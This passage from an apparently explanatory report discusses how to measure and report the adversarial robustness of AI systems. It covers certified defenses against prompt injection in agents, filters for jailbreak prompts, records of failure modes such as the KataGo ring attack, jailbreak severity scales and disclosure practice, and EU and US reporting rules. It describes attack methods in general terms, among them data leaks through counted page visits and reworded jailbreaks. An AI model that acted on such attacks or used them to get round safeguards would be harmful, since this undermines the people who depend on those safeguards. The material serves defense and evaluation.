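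Both designs leave some harms uncovered. An injected message can make a summary false without triggering any forbidden action, and the user may act on that summary. The protection also depends on good policies, which somebody has to write. If the system asks for approval too often, users get into the habit of clicking "yes". Information can also leak indirectly. If a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

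Even so, this is the most useful kind of guarantee available for agents. It holds against adaptive attacks because it doesn't depend on the model recognizing them. Enforcing it with CaMeL lowered task completion on AgentDojo by seven points. A developer who reports such a guarantee should publish the policy, the share of tasks completed with the policy on, and how often the agent asks for approval. Attack tests are still needed to check for false summaries and other harms the policy doesn't address, and to find bugs in the interpreter.

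### Certificates for language model outputs

Researchers have also tried to certify the inputs and outputs of language models. So far, they have proved only narrow properties.

In 2023, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a filter called erase-and-check. It checks a prompt and every version of it with up to $d$ tokens (words or parts of words) removed from the end, and blocks the prompt if it classifies any of them as harmful. If an attacker adds up to $d$ tokens to the end of a request that the filter classifies as harmful, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter is certain to block the prompt.

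The defense erases tokens the attacker might have added and checks what remains. If the attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt, this takes 21 checks. If the attacker can insert them anywhere in a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long, it takes more than $10^{20}$. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check has an independent 1% chance of flagging a harmless prompt, and a single flag blocks the prompt, 21 checks block about 19% of harmless prompts. The proof doesn't apply to an attacker who rewords the request, which many jailbreaks do.

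Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) certified answers that a model bases on retrieved documents. Their system, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. In a simple vote over ten passages, an answer that wins seven to three would still win at least six to four if the attacker controlled one passage. The guarantee fails once the attacker controls enough passages, and it suits short factual answers better than long texts.

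A bound on the output itself comes from *Shh, don't say that!* (2025) by Emde, Paren and colleagues. Their method adds a small guide model, trained only on texts about the permitted subject, which never sees the prompt. The system releases an answer only if the main model's probability for it is not too far above the guide's. Otherwise, it tries again, up to $T$ times. For any answer $y$ of $N$ tokens and any prompt $x$,

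$$\mathbb{P}[\text{the system answers } y \mid x] \;\leq\; T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y)$$

where $G(y)$ is the guide's probability and $k$ sets how strict the comparison is. The proof is short. In each attempt, the system can release $y$ only if the main model's probability is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$, so the chance of releasing it in that attempt can't be higher.

With $k = 1$, the main model's average probability per token may be at most twice the guide's. If the guide assigns a 100-token off-topic answer an average probability of 1% per token, the chance of releasing that answer in one attempt is at most $0.02^{100}$, or about $10^{-170}$, whatever the attacker writes. But this bound applies to one exact text, and there are far more than $10^{170}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, so it doesn't by itself make the total chance of an off-topic answer small. It also gives little protection against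 harmful answers on the permitted subject, to which the guide may assign a fairly high probability.

None of these methods proves that a general-purpose assistant won't help with a harmful request. They can support a claim about a narrow product, such as a customer service bot that should discuss only tax forms, but attack success rates remain the main evidence for general models.

### Which figure should lead a report

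| System and threat | Leading figure | What should stand next to it |
|---|---|---|
| Small network whose inputs have known physical ranges | Share of required properties proved | Attacks on the deployed code |
| Image classifier facing small changes to the image file | Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, as a range | Clean accuracy, and that of the best ordinary model |
| Image classifier facing stickers or other large changes | Accuracy under realistic adaptive attacks | The number of tests and the attackers' resources |
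| Sensor system facing noise but no attacker | Failure rate under measured disturbances | Worst-case results, in case an attacker appears |
| Agent that can take consequential actions | The actions that its design rules out | Tasks completed, and attack success rates for the remaining risks |
| General-purpose language model | Attack success rate at a stated number of attempts | Results for attackers who adapt |

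A report should lead with a certified figure only if the perturbation budget covers what the expected attacker can do and the figure is high enough to rely on. A certified accuracy of 35% at a budget of 8/255 may meet the first condition but rarely meets the second.

For an agent, the design guarantee should come first even if the attack success rate is very low. A buyer needs to know whether an attacker who finds a new trick can empty a bank account or only spoil a summary, and an attack success rate doesn't measure that.

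## Recording known failure modes

A record of known failures has one entry for each failure mode, such as "reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign when there is a pale sticker on its lower half." That description is specific enough for somebody to act on, unlike a statistic such as "misreads 3% of road signs."

### What an entry contains

An entry should let other people reproduce the failure, judge how much it matters and check whether it still occurs. The example below is invented and concerns a classifier that reads road signs for a self-driving car.

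| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A pale sticker on the lower half of a stop sign, covering 5% to 15% of it |
| Conditions | Daylight, 10 to 30 metres from the sign; nobody has tested it at night |
| Effect | The classifier returns "speed limit" with a median confidence of 93%, and the car doesn't brake |
| Severity | 10 out of 10, since the car may enter a junction without stopping and kill someone |
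| Frequency of the trigger | Similar stickers on 3 of 9,000 stop signs on public roads (0.03%; 95% interval 0.007% to 0.1%) |
| Failures when the trigger is present | 12 of 60 stickered signs (20%; 11% to 32%) |
| How found | A test driver had to brake by hand; engineers then reproduced the error with stickers on a closed road |
| Detection | Comparing the label with a map of known stop signs exposed 9 of the 12 errors |
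| Mitigation | The car stops wherever the map shows a stop sign, whatever the classifier returns |
| Remaining risk | On 3 of the 60 signs (5%; 1% to 14%) the classifier erred and the map had no entry; temporary signs are never on the map |
| Versions and settings | Classifier 4.2.0 to 4.2.6, front camera B, confidence threshold 80%; version 4.3 not yet tested |
| Status | Open |

Engineers need to know both how often a trigger occurs and how often the system fails when it does. If about 0.03% of stop signs have stickers on them and the classifier misreads 20% of those, stickers cause it to misread about one stop sign in 15,000. Reporting the two rates separately is useful because they change for different reasons. Retraining the classifier affects only the 20%, while an increase in people putting stickers on signs affects only the 0.03%.

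The recorded effect includes the model's confidence because 93% is above the car's threshold of 80%, so the car doesn't slow down. How people found the failure also matters, because if a driver came across it in his first week, there are probably more like it.

Developers need the version field because they often assume that a new model no longer has the old one's problems. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) examined the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found that a public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked unchanged. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. Sending a known prompt to a new model costs almost nothing, so developers should rerun every entry in the record on each new version, including those they have marked as repaired.

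### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers in other fields have kept records like this since the 1940s, when the US military wrote down a procedure for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In its common form, a team works through a design part by part:

1. List the ways in which each part can fail.
2. Work out what each failure would do to the whole system and to people.
3. Rate its severity, its occurrence (how often it happens) and its detection from 1 to 10. A high detection rating means that the failure is hard to notice before it does harm.
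4. Multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number.
5. Change the design where the number is high, and rate it again.

$$\text{risk priority number} = \text{severity} \times \text{occurrence} \times \text{detection}$$

Car makers long used a scale that rates occurrence at 4 for one failure in 10,000 and at 3 for one in 100,000. One in 15,000 falls between the two, and a cautious team would choose 4. If the team also rates detection at 4, because the map exposes most of the errors, the stop-sign failure scores 10 × 4 × 4 = 160.

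Multiplying the ratings is crude because they are ranks, so a severity of 10 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 5 in any measurable sense. A fatal fault with ratings of 10, 2 and 2 gets the same score of 40 as a nuisance with ratings of 2, 4 and 5. In 2019, the American and German car industries replaced the multiplication in their joint handbook with a lookup table that gives severity the most weight.

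More seriously for systems under attack, the occurrence rating assumes that failures happen by chance. The rate of one in 15,000 is an average over the signs a car happens to pass and the stickers people happen to put on them. An attacker can buy the same car, test a few stickers on a quiet road, and put one that works on a sign at the junction he chooses. The chance of failure at that junction approaches 100%, which raises the occurrence rating to 10. If he picks a temporary stop sign, the map doesn't help either, and the detection rating also becomes 10. The risk priority number then rises from 160 to 1,000, although the classifier and its flaw haven't changed.

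Backup systems also protect less against attacks than against random errors. If two cameras each independently misread one sign in 10,000, both will misread the same sign once in 100 million. But a sticker that makes one camera misread a sign will probably make the other misread it too, especially if both use the same network.

For deliberate failures, a record should replace the occurrence rating with an estimate of how hard the attack is:

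- the chance of success within a stated number of attempts
- the money, time, skill and access that the attacker needs
- whether the method is already public
- whether one successful attack works on every copy of the system

The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, similarly rates attacks by the time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and opportunity they require. The record should keep the ordinary occurrence rating next to this estimate, since stickers also end up on signs by accident.

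### A failure that survived its repair

KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out, amateurs can easily defeat the attacker. The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the threat until it can no longer save the ring, and loses the whole ring at once.

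The attacker creates such a ring in nearly every game. These rings are rare in ordinary play, so an analysis based on ordinary games would have given this failure a very low occurrence rating.

KataGo examines possible future positions before choosing a move, and its users call each examination a visit. The attack beat it even at up to ten million visits per move. Several other superhuman programs have the same weakness. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat them convincingly, so an entry for this failure should list them too.

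KataGo's developer then tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this fix and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024).

| Defence | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from attacks | KataGo's developer added known attack positions to the training data | New ring attackers won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits, and 56% against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits |
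| Repeated adversarial training | The researchers trained attackers and defender in turn, over many rounds | A newly trained attacker still beat the defender |
| A different kind of network | A vision transformer replaced KataGo's convolutional network | A newly trained attacker still beat it |

The May 2024 version of KataGo had already trained on positions from the attackers that beat its predecessor. Tseng and colleagues trained an older attacker further, and it learned to build a larger, oblong ring. They also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo plays a stone that gives away two others.

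The repairs helped somewhat, since the new attackers won less often than the original one had against an undefended KataGo. Tseng and colleagues think that training on attacks may narrow the range of attacks that work. But few settings favour a defender more than Go, where the rules are fixed, practice games are unlimited and the program is already superhuman. A developer trying to repair a similar weakness in a language model will probably have less success.

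An entry should count as closed only after new attacks, trained or written against the repaired version with about as much effort as the original attack took, have failed. Developers tend to close an entry once the old attack stops working, which would have been a mistake after each KataGo repair. The entry should also describe the failure broadly enough to stay true from one version to the next. "Loses rings of stones of any shape" would have stayed true through both versions, unlike "loses to this attacker".

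### How published documentation treats failures

Most developers publish much less than this. The usual format is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It is a short document with nine sections, including the model's intended use, training data, test results and caveats. Its main innovation was to break down the results by group. In the worked example, a smile detector wrongly labelled older men as smiling more often than it did other people. This is a useful description of a failure mode because it gives a trigger and an effect. However, the format has no section for attacks and no place for a failure's history, such as who found it and whether a repair worked.

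Many developers don't document their models' weaknesses. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 74% of the cards had something in the section on training, but only about 17% had anything on limitations and 15% on evaluation. The limitations section covers weaknesses of any kind, so the share of cards that use it to describe failures under attack is at most about 17% and probably much lower. Many of the cards belong to hobby projects, where an incomplete card does little harm, but the figures are more worrying for models that other people build into products.

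Developers of large language models now usually publish a system card with each major release, covering the whole product, including its filters. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 printed harmful answers from an early version next to the released version's better answers. Readers could see exactly what had gone wrong, but mostly for failures that OpenAI believed it had already reduced. Recent cards include more numbers, especially attack success rates. But a success rate doesn't show which attacks got through, so customers can't tell whether those attacks would matter in their own products or test whether their own filters stop them.

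Since 1999, a public list called CVE has given each known software security flaw its own number, and an entry normally states which versions have the flaw. A hospital or a bank can look up the software it runs and see what needs an update. Model cards don't offer this, because each card describes one model at one time and nobody has to revise it when a tester later finds a new failure.

### The Frontier Model Forum's rating for jailbreaks

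A long list of failures is hard to use unless its readers can tell the serious ones from the trivial. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published version 1.0 of a rating for jailbreaks that get around a model's cybersecurity safeguards. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists its four factors:

- Capability gain: what the jailbreak lets the model do that it would otherwise refuse.
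- Capability scope: how broad or powerful that ability is.
- Ease of deployment: how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice.
- Ease of discovery: how easily others can find and reproduce it.

Capability gain and scope describe severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery describe likelihood. The two likelihood factors replace the occurrence rating in failure mode and effects analysis, and they suit an attacker much better. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that raters score each factor from 0 to 3 and add severity to likelihood to get a rating from low to critical. The Forum plans to try the rating on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026.

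Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar scale a few months before, with more detail on how to score. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rater scores four factors much like the Forum's and adds them up. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating, which the rater can raise. The rater might do so if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

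The rater measures capability gain against the tools that attackers already have, so each rating needs a date. Anthropic gives the example of a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in software that thousands of products contain. This would have been serious in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same answer from the same model gets a zero.

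This comparison with existing tools is sensible for a single jailbreak, but it can lower every developer's ratings even as attackers become more capable. If five developers release equally capable models, each can rate its own jailbreaks as minor because the other four models provide the same help.

Discoverability has a similar problem. In Anthropic's draft, a public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. So a developer can lower the rating by persuading the finder to stay quiet, without fixing anything.

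Adding up points also shares the weakness of the risk priority number. On the Forum's scale, a jailbreak with scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0 would give attackers a powerful new ability but is very hard to find and use. One with scores of 1, 1, 2 and 2 gives modest help to almost anyone. Both add up to 6, though a developer should probably worry more about the first, which becomes critical once someone posts it online. Anthropic's rule that a rater can raise the level partly fixes this.

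The rating also doesn't account for the product in which the jailbreak is used. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that an incident's severity depends on its consequences, such as whether it led to unauthorized access or triggered automated actions. A jailbreak that is harmless in a chatbot may be disastrous in an agent with access to customer records, so companies that build on a model have to rate severity again for their own system.

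Others have proposed different scales. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a company that collects reports of jailbreaks, computes a score out of 10 mostly from how widely a technique works:

$$10 \times (0.25\,V + 0.15\,M + 0.30\,S + 0.30\,F)$$

Here $V$ is the share of vendors affected, $M$ the share of models, $S$ the share of forbidden subjects the technique can be adapted to, and $F$ the average quality of the answers. A technique that affects 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with answers of 80% quality, scores 6.95. The inputs are measurable, which is an advantage over judgements such as "ease of discovery". But the score doesn't measure how much the answers add to what a search engine would provide, so a technique that gets every model to repeat public information could score 10.

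Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's draft with the systems for ordinary software flaws. CVSS scores how severe a flaw is. EPSS uses data on past attacks to estimate the chance that somebody will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. SSVC leads the user through a few questions to a decision, such as whether to repair the flaw at once. Software companies needed all three because attackers ever exploit only a small share of published flaws, and severity alone is a poor guide to which ones. The new jailbreak scales are closest to CVSS. Nobody can build an equivalent of EPSS until there are records of which jailbreaks criminals use.

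The harshest criticism is about who writes the scale. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Amazon got Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to look for security holes, reportedly just by asking it to "fix this code". The US government then restricted exports of the model, which was unavailable for three weeks. Less capable models, including the open Kimi K2.7, could find the same holes. Techzine agrees with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor, but objects that the company is now trying to write rules for the whole industry.

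Anthropic's draft, which appeared just after this episode, would rate the Amazon jailbreak at or near zero for capability gain. That rating is probably right, but it would be more convincing from someone whose product wasn't at stake. Moving the scale to the Forum doesn't solve this problem, because the Forum's members are the developers whose models the jailbreaks affect.

### Whether publishing failures helps attackers

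An attacker can reproduce a failure from the same entry an engineer would use. This concern is reasonable, because once the DeepSeek jailbreak was public, anyone with access to the new model could use it. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build a working attack from a public report or from the fix alone.

The usual argument for publishing known failures comes from software security and depends on a repair being available. Anthropic cites the long-held view in that field that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same report, and adds that the US government has taken the same position. A software company can often close a hole within weeks, and its customers install the update. But KataGo's developer knew exactly how the ring attack worked and still hadn't stopped it after repeated attempts. If a failure has no repair, publishing how to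 trigger it gives attackers a method that will work for years.

Keeping a failure secret is also harmful, because customers keep using the system in ways they would avoid if they knew about the failure, and other developers don't learn that their models may share it. A developer who expects the failure to stay private also has less reason to fix it. The sensible course is to publish the existence and consequences of every serious failure, and to be much more careful about publishing how to reproduce it.

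Staged disclosure is one way to do this:

1. The finder reports the failure privately to the developer, and to other developers whose systems are likely to share it.
2. They agree on its severity and on a deadline. Ninety days is common for software.
3. At the deadline, the finder publishes the type of failure, its effect and the affected versions, whether or not there is a repair.
4. The exact prompts or images follow once new attacks on the repaired system have failed.

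For language models, this process often breaks down when the finder and the developer have to agree. Gleave and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release, and even he finds that they dispute the severity of findings, decide on their own when to make repairs, and don't promise to act. He has an interest in the matter because he reports such findings himself. Still, a common severity scale would remove the dispute over severity, provided that a third party could assign the score when finder and developer disagree.

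Some details should never become public, such as a prompt that reliably produces instructions for a weapon. Developers can put these in a confidential annex for outside testers, regulators and large customers. In the stop-sign example, they could state publicly that certain stickers cause misreadings and that cars depend on the map at stop signs, and put the shape, colour and position of the most effective stickers in the annex. They should also publish the number of entries withheld and the highest severity among them, so that readers don't mistake a system with many withheld failures for one with few known failures.

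Developers also exchange information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an information-sharing agreement from March 2025, a progress update on sharing threats and vulnerabilities from February 2026, and a brief on incident reporting from May 2026. Such exchanges can warn a rival that its model has the same weakness without alerting attackers, but they don't inform customers who aren't part of the agreement.

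Near misses are easier to share than successful attacks, since the safeguards held and nobody was harmed. Frueh reports that Jonathan How, a member of the National Academies committee, called for developers to report safety incidents openly, including near misses. Aviation has done this since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. The regulator generally doesn't punish an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly.

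Near misses also provide more data than accidents. In the stop-sign entry, the map exposed 9 of 12 errors, or about three for every one it missed. A company that logs only collisions would take a long time to notice the failure. Attacks that a filter blocks are near misses too, and a sudden rise in one kind may mean that somebody is close to finding a way through.

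## What laws and standards require to be reported

The laws and standards in force or in preparation in early December 2026 mostly require developers to test their systems, give the results to customers or authorities, and justify their methods. Few developers have to publish a full record of failures or a range for accuracy under attack, and none of the rules described below sets a minimum for that accuracy.

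### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed reporting duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that rank job applicants or score borrowers, and safety components of products such as medical devices. An app that tells moles from melanomas would probably be high-risk. The duties apply mainly to the provider, normally the company that develops the system, rather than to the deployer, the organization that uses it.

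The central requirement, in *Article 15* (European Commission), is that high-risk systems have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. The article uses "robustness" for resistance to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and deals with adversarial examples under cybersecurity. A provider who tests the app on blurred and badly lit photographs therefore has evidence of robustness in the Act's sense, but no evidence about attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on both.

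The provider has to write instructions for use and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what goes into the instructions, and its *Annex IV* page lists what goes into the technical documentation.

| What the provider must state | Where |
|---|---|
| The level of accuracy and its metrics | Instructions for use |
| The levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that deployers can expect | Instructions for use |
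| Known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels | Instructions for use |
| Risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from normal use and foreseeable misuse | Instructions for use |
| Test procedures, metrics, logs, and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed | Technical documentation |
| Why the performance metrics suit this system | Technical documentation |
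| Cybersecurity measures and foreseeable unintended outcomes | Technical documentation |

Deployers get the instructions. Authorities can ask for the technical documentation, but the provider doesn't have to publish it.

The duty to state known circumstances comes close to requiring a record of failures. If the provider knows that a patterned sticker next to a lesion makes the app miss melanomas, it should mention this in the instructions, but it doesn't have to include how often the sticker has this effect, who discovered the problem or whether a repair failed.

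None of the three texts specifies an attack, a perturbation budget or a pass mark. Article 15 only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The texts don't mention calibration either. Providers must explain how to interpret the output "where applicable", and an authority could take this to include confidence scores. But a provider could argue that it only has to explain what the score means, not report how often labels with 90% confidence are right.

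### Later dates and unfinished standards

Providers don't have to meet these requirements yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

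A system already on the market before the requirements apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are new units of the same system. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the melanoma app goes on sale in July 2028, its provider may never have to declare a level of cybersecurity. The exemption may also discourage repairs, since retraining a model to stop an attack could count as a significant change and make all the requirements apply.

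The Digital Omnibus also lets the Commission limit how Article 15 applies to some regulated products if the laws covering those products protect people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own evidence. Of these, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently require assessment by an outside body. A lender's credit model could therefore go into use before anyone outside the company has looked at its attack tests.

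Harmonised standards are supposed to provide the missing detail. These are European standards whose references the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a provider who follows one meets the legal requirements it covers. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on subjects including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

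The Commission announced the first reference to a harmonized standard on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. In its bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the law firm Arthur Cox explains that this standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. It concerns how a provider organizes its work, so a well-organized provider can still sell a model that fails under attack.

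The standards on robustness and cybersecurity are less advanced:

- prEN 18229-2 covers accuracy and robustness. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* entry shows that the comment period there closed on 6 January 2026. The entry describes the requirements as high-level and horizontal, meaning that they apply across sectors, so they may leave the choice of budget and pass mark open.
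- prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* entry gives May 2026 as the date it went out for comment and January 2027 as the planned publication date. The draft is meant to provide objective criteria for whether a measure deals adequately with a given vulnerability.

In September 2026, Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on quality and standards, listed five major published documents from the responsible committee, none of them about robustness or cybersecurity.

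To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft can skip the final vote if the national members support it at the comment stage. The committee will then deal with any comments in the next version of the standard, so even if an expert points out that a draft accepts a weak attack test, the first version may still include the flaw. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request to the Commission in late November to make the process more open. Openness matters because the standards may define "appropriate" in practice.

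Providers can also show compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. The Digital Omnibus confirms that a system meeting that law's essential requirements also meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the provider's declaration covers them. An authority should check that the declaration covers adversarial examples, not just passwords and software updates.

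### Guidance from Spain, ISO and NIST

Until the standards are ready, providers can use national guidance, such as the non-binding robustness guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency. Under this guide, the provider sets the robustness goals, chooses the metrics, and plans experiments using formal, statistical or empirical methods, or a mixture. The documentation must state the minimum values the provider guarantees.

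If the results are too low, the provider can revise the metrics, the experiments or the analysis and try again. This is reasonable during development, but it also lets a provider keep changing the test until the system passes, so the final report should include the failed rounds.

The guide's robustness metrics are mostly ordinary performance measures, such as the confusion matrix, which counts how often a model mistakes each label for another. They measure robustness only if the provider computes them on disturbed or attacked inputs. AESIA covers attacks in a separate cybersecurity guide.

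One of the guide's examples is a system that helps police identify false reports of crimes. The provider randomly replaces 5% of the words in each report and checks whether the classification changes. This is a fair test of sensitivity to careless wording. But there are more than 10⁴⁶ ways to replace ten words in a 200-word report from a list of 1,000 words, and someone who wants the police to believe a false report will search for the one most likely to get it classified as genuine.

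AESIA refers to ISO/IEC 24029, an international series of documents on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, gives an overview, and Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. The guide describes five properties that a provider can specify and test:

- Reliability: later estimates are consistent with the initial ones.
- Stability: the output stays the same, or nearly so, over a stated range of inputs.
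- Sensitivity: the output varies by no more than a stated amount. For example, an insulin pump must keep the dose within the manufacturer's limits.
- Relevance: the right inputs influence the output.
- Reachability: a system that acts repeatedly in its environment reaches its goals or avoids dangerous states.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is voluntary and lets its users choose the range of inputs and the pass mark. Verifiers can prove stability for some networks, but a provider could follow Part 2 correctly and prove it only for changes of 0.1/255 per colour value, which are too small for an ordinary image file to store. A buyer learns very little from the claim "tested according to ISO/IEC 24029-2" unless the provider also states the range.

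NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), last revised in March 2025, classifies attacks and defences. It is also voluntary and doesn't require any reporting, but it is useful because it describes the limits of defences. Adversarial training and randomized smoothing tend to reduce accuracy on clean inputs, and formal verification is hard to scale. Many other defences are supported by experiments but have no theoretical guarantee. For language models, NIST suggests that developers assume prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted text, and design the system accordingly. A developer who cites AI 100-2 should therefore report what the system's design prevents, in addition to the attack success rate.

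### Medical devices and aircraft

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a melanoma app usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that companies report performance with confidence intervals, both overall and for groups of patients. It also recommends that the labelling describe known limitations, such as kinds of patients who were rare in the training data. The draft suggests a model card as one way to present this information.

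The uncertainty in these intervals comes from the size of the test. If the app recognizes 180 of 200 melanomas, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval from 85% to 93%. The interval applies only to images like those in the test, so an attacker could still reduce the sensitivity to zero.

The FDA treats attacks as a cybersecurity issue. Its draft mentions altered inputs and poisoned training data among the threats to consider, but doesn't specify an attack to test against or a minimum accuracy under attack. US law also requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. Most of the evidence goes to the FDA's reviewers, while users mainly see the labelling.

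Aviation rules set requirements according to the consequences of a failure. The baseline of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour applies to the most dangerous failures of a whole system, so engineers can meet it by adding independent checks around a much less reliable neural network. They still need evidence about the network itself, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed the idea of learning assurance, meaning documented evidence that the data, training and final model are good enough for the intended use.

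EASA's guidance from March 2024 covers machine learning that assists or works with pilots and other staff. Applicants define the conditions in which the system will operate and test whether the model is stable across those conditions and robust in adverse ones. They also give a limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on its development data. For large networks, such limits are often too loose to be useful. The guidance accepts formal methods as one source of evidence, and these methods are practical for small networks such as those used for collision avoidance.

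In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The AI Act's requirements don't apply directly to aircraft, but under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. "Appropriate" may therefore get a more concrete meaning in aviation than elsewhere.

### Developers of frontier models

Article 55 of the AI Act sets separate rules for large general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale. Their developers must carry out and document adversarial testing. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined. According to the Digital Omnibus, a code of practice doesn't give a presumption of conformity, but developers can rely on an approved one to show that they comply.

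California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in effect since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | EU code of practice, safety chapter | California |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about safeguards | A report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test | A published framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a summary of the risk assessment for each new model |
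| Who gets it | The Commission's AI Office; the public gets a summary where this is needed to deal with the risks | The public, though developers can remove trade secrets and security details |
| Outside testing | Required, unless the model is as safe as an already assessed one or the developer can't find a qualified tester | Not required, but the developer must state how far outside evaluators were involved |
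| Standard for safeguards | "Sufficiently robust" under attacks such as jailbreaks | None |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar publication duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

Neither the code nor the California law requires developers to report an attack success rate at a stated number of attempts. The samples required by the code are still useful because the AI Office can read them to check whether the judge counted harmful answers correctly. In California, a developer could summarize its tests without stating whether the attackers adapted to the safeguards. But the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that publishes a near-zero success rate for old attacks while knowing that a new one works might be breaking the law.

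### Two ways to show an "appropriate" level

Suppose an insurer uses the melanoma app to check claims, and a dishonest clinic alters photographs of harmless moles so that the insurer pays for removing them. As in the earlier example, the provider has tested the app on 1,000 photographs. The app classified 950 correctly when they were unaltered and 710 correctly under every attack, and a verifier proved 600 safe. The provider could offer either the 710 or the 600 to show that the app has an appropriate level of cybersecurity.

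| | Proved bound | Attack test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At least 60% of the photographs are safe from any change of up to 8/255 per colour value | 71% survived all the attacks tried within the same budget |
| What the regulator can repeat | The proofs for a random sample of the 600 photographs, preferably with a different verifier | The provider's attacks on new photographs, and new attacks on the 710 survivors |
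| What the regulator should ask for | The deployed model and the code that prepares the photographs | Logs of all attempts, and proof that the attacks work on an undefended model |
| What remains unknown | Whether the clinic will use larger changes | Whether better attacks exist, and whether the clinic will use larger changes |

The regulator can check 60 randomly chosen proofs in at most 17 hours, at 1,000 seconds each. If all 60 hold up, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the 600 proofs are faulty. Repeating the attack test on 200 new photographs gives a result accurate to within about six percentage points. This is enough to expose a provider whose real figure is 40%, but not one who has exaggerated by three points. A provider could also use PROSAC to support a claim about future photographs, but only for the attack tested.

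But neither figure shows whether the level is appropriate. The attack worked on about one in four of the photographs the app classified correctly. If the insurer pays automatically, a clinic that submits 100 altered photographs can expect about 25 false payments, which is surely too many. The same app may be good enough if a doctor examines a tissue sample before the insurer pays.

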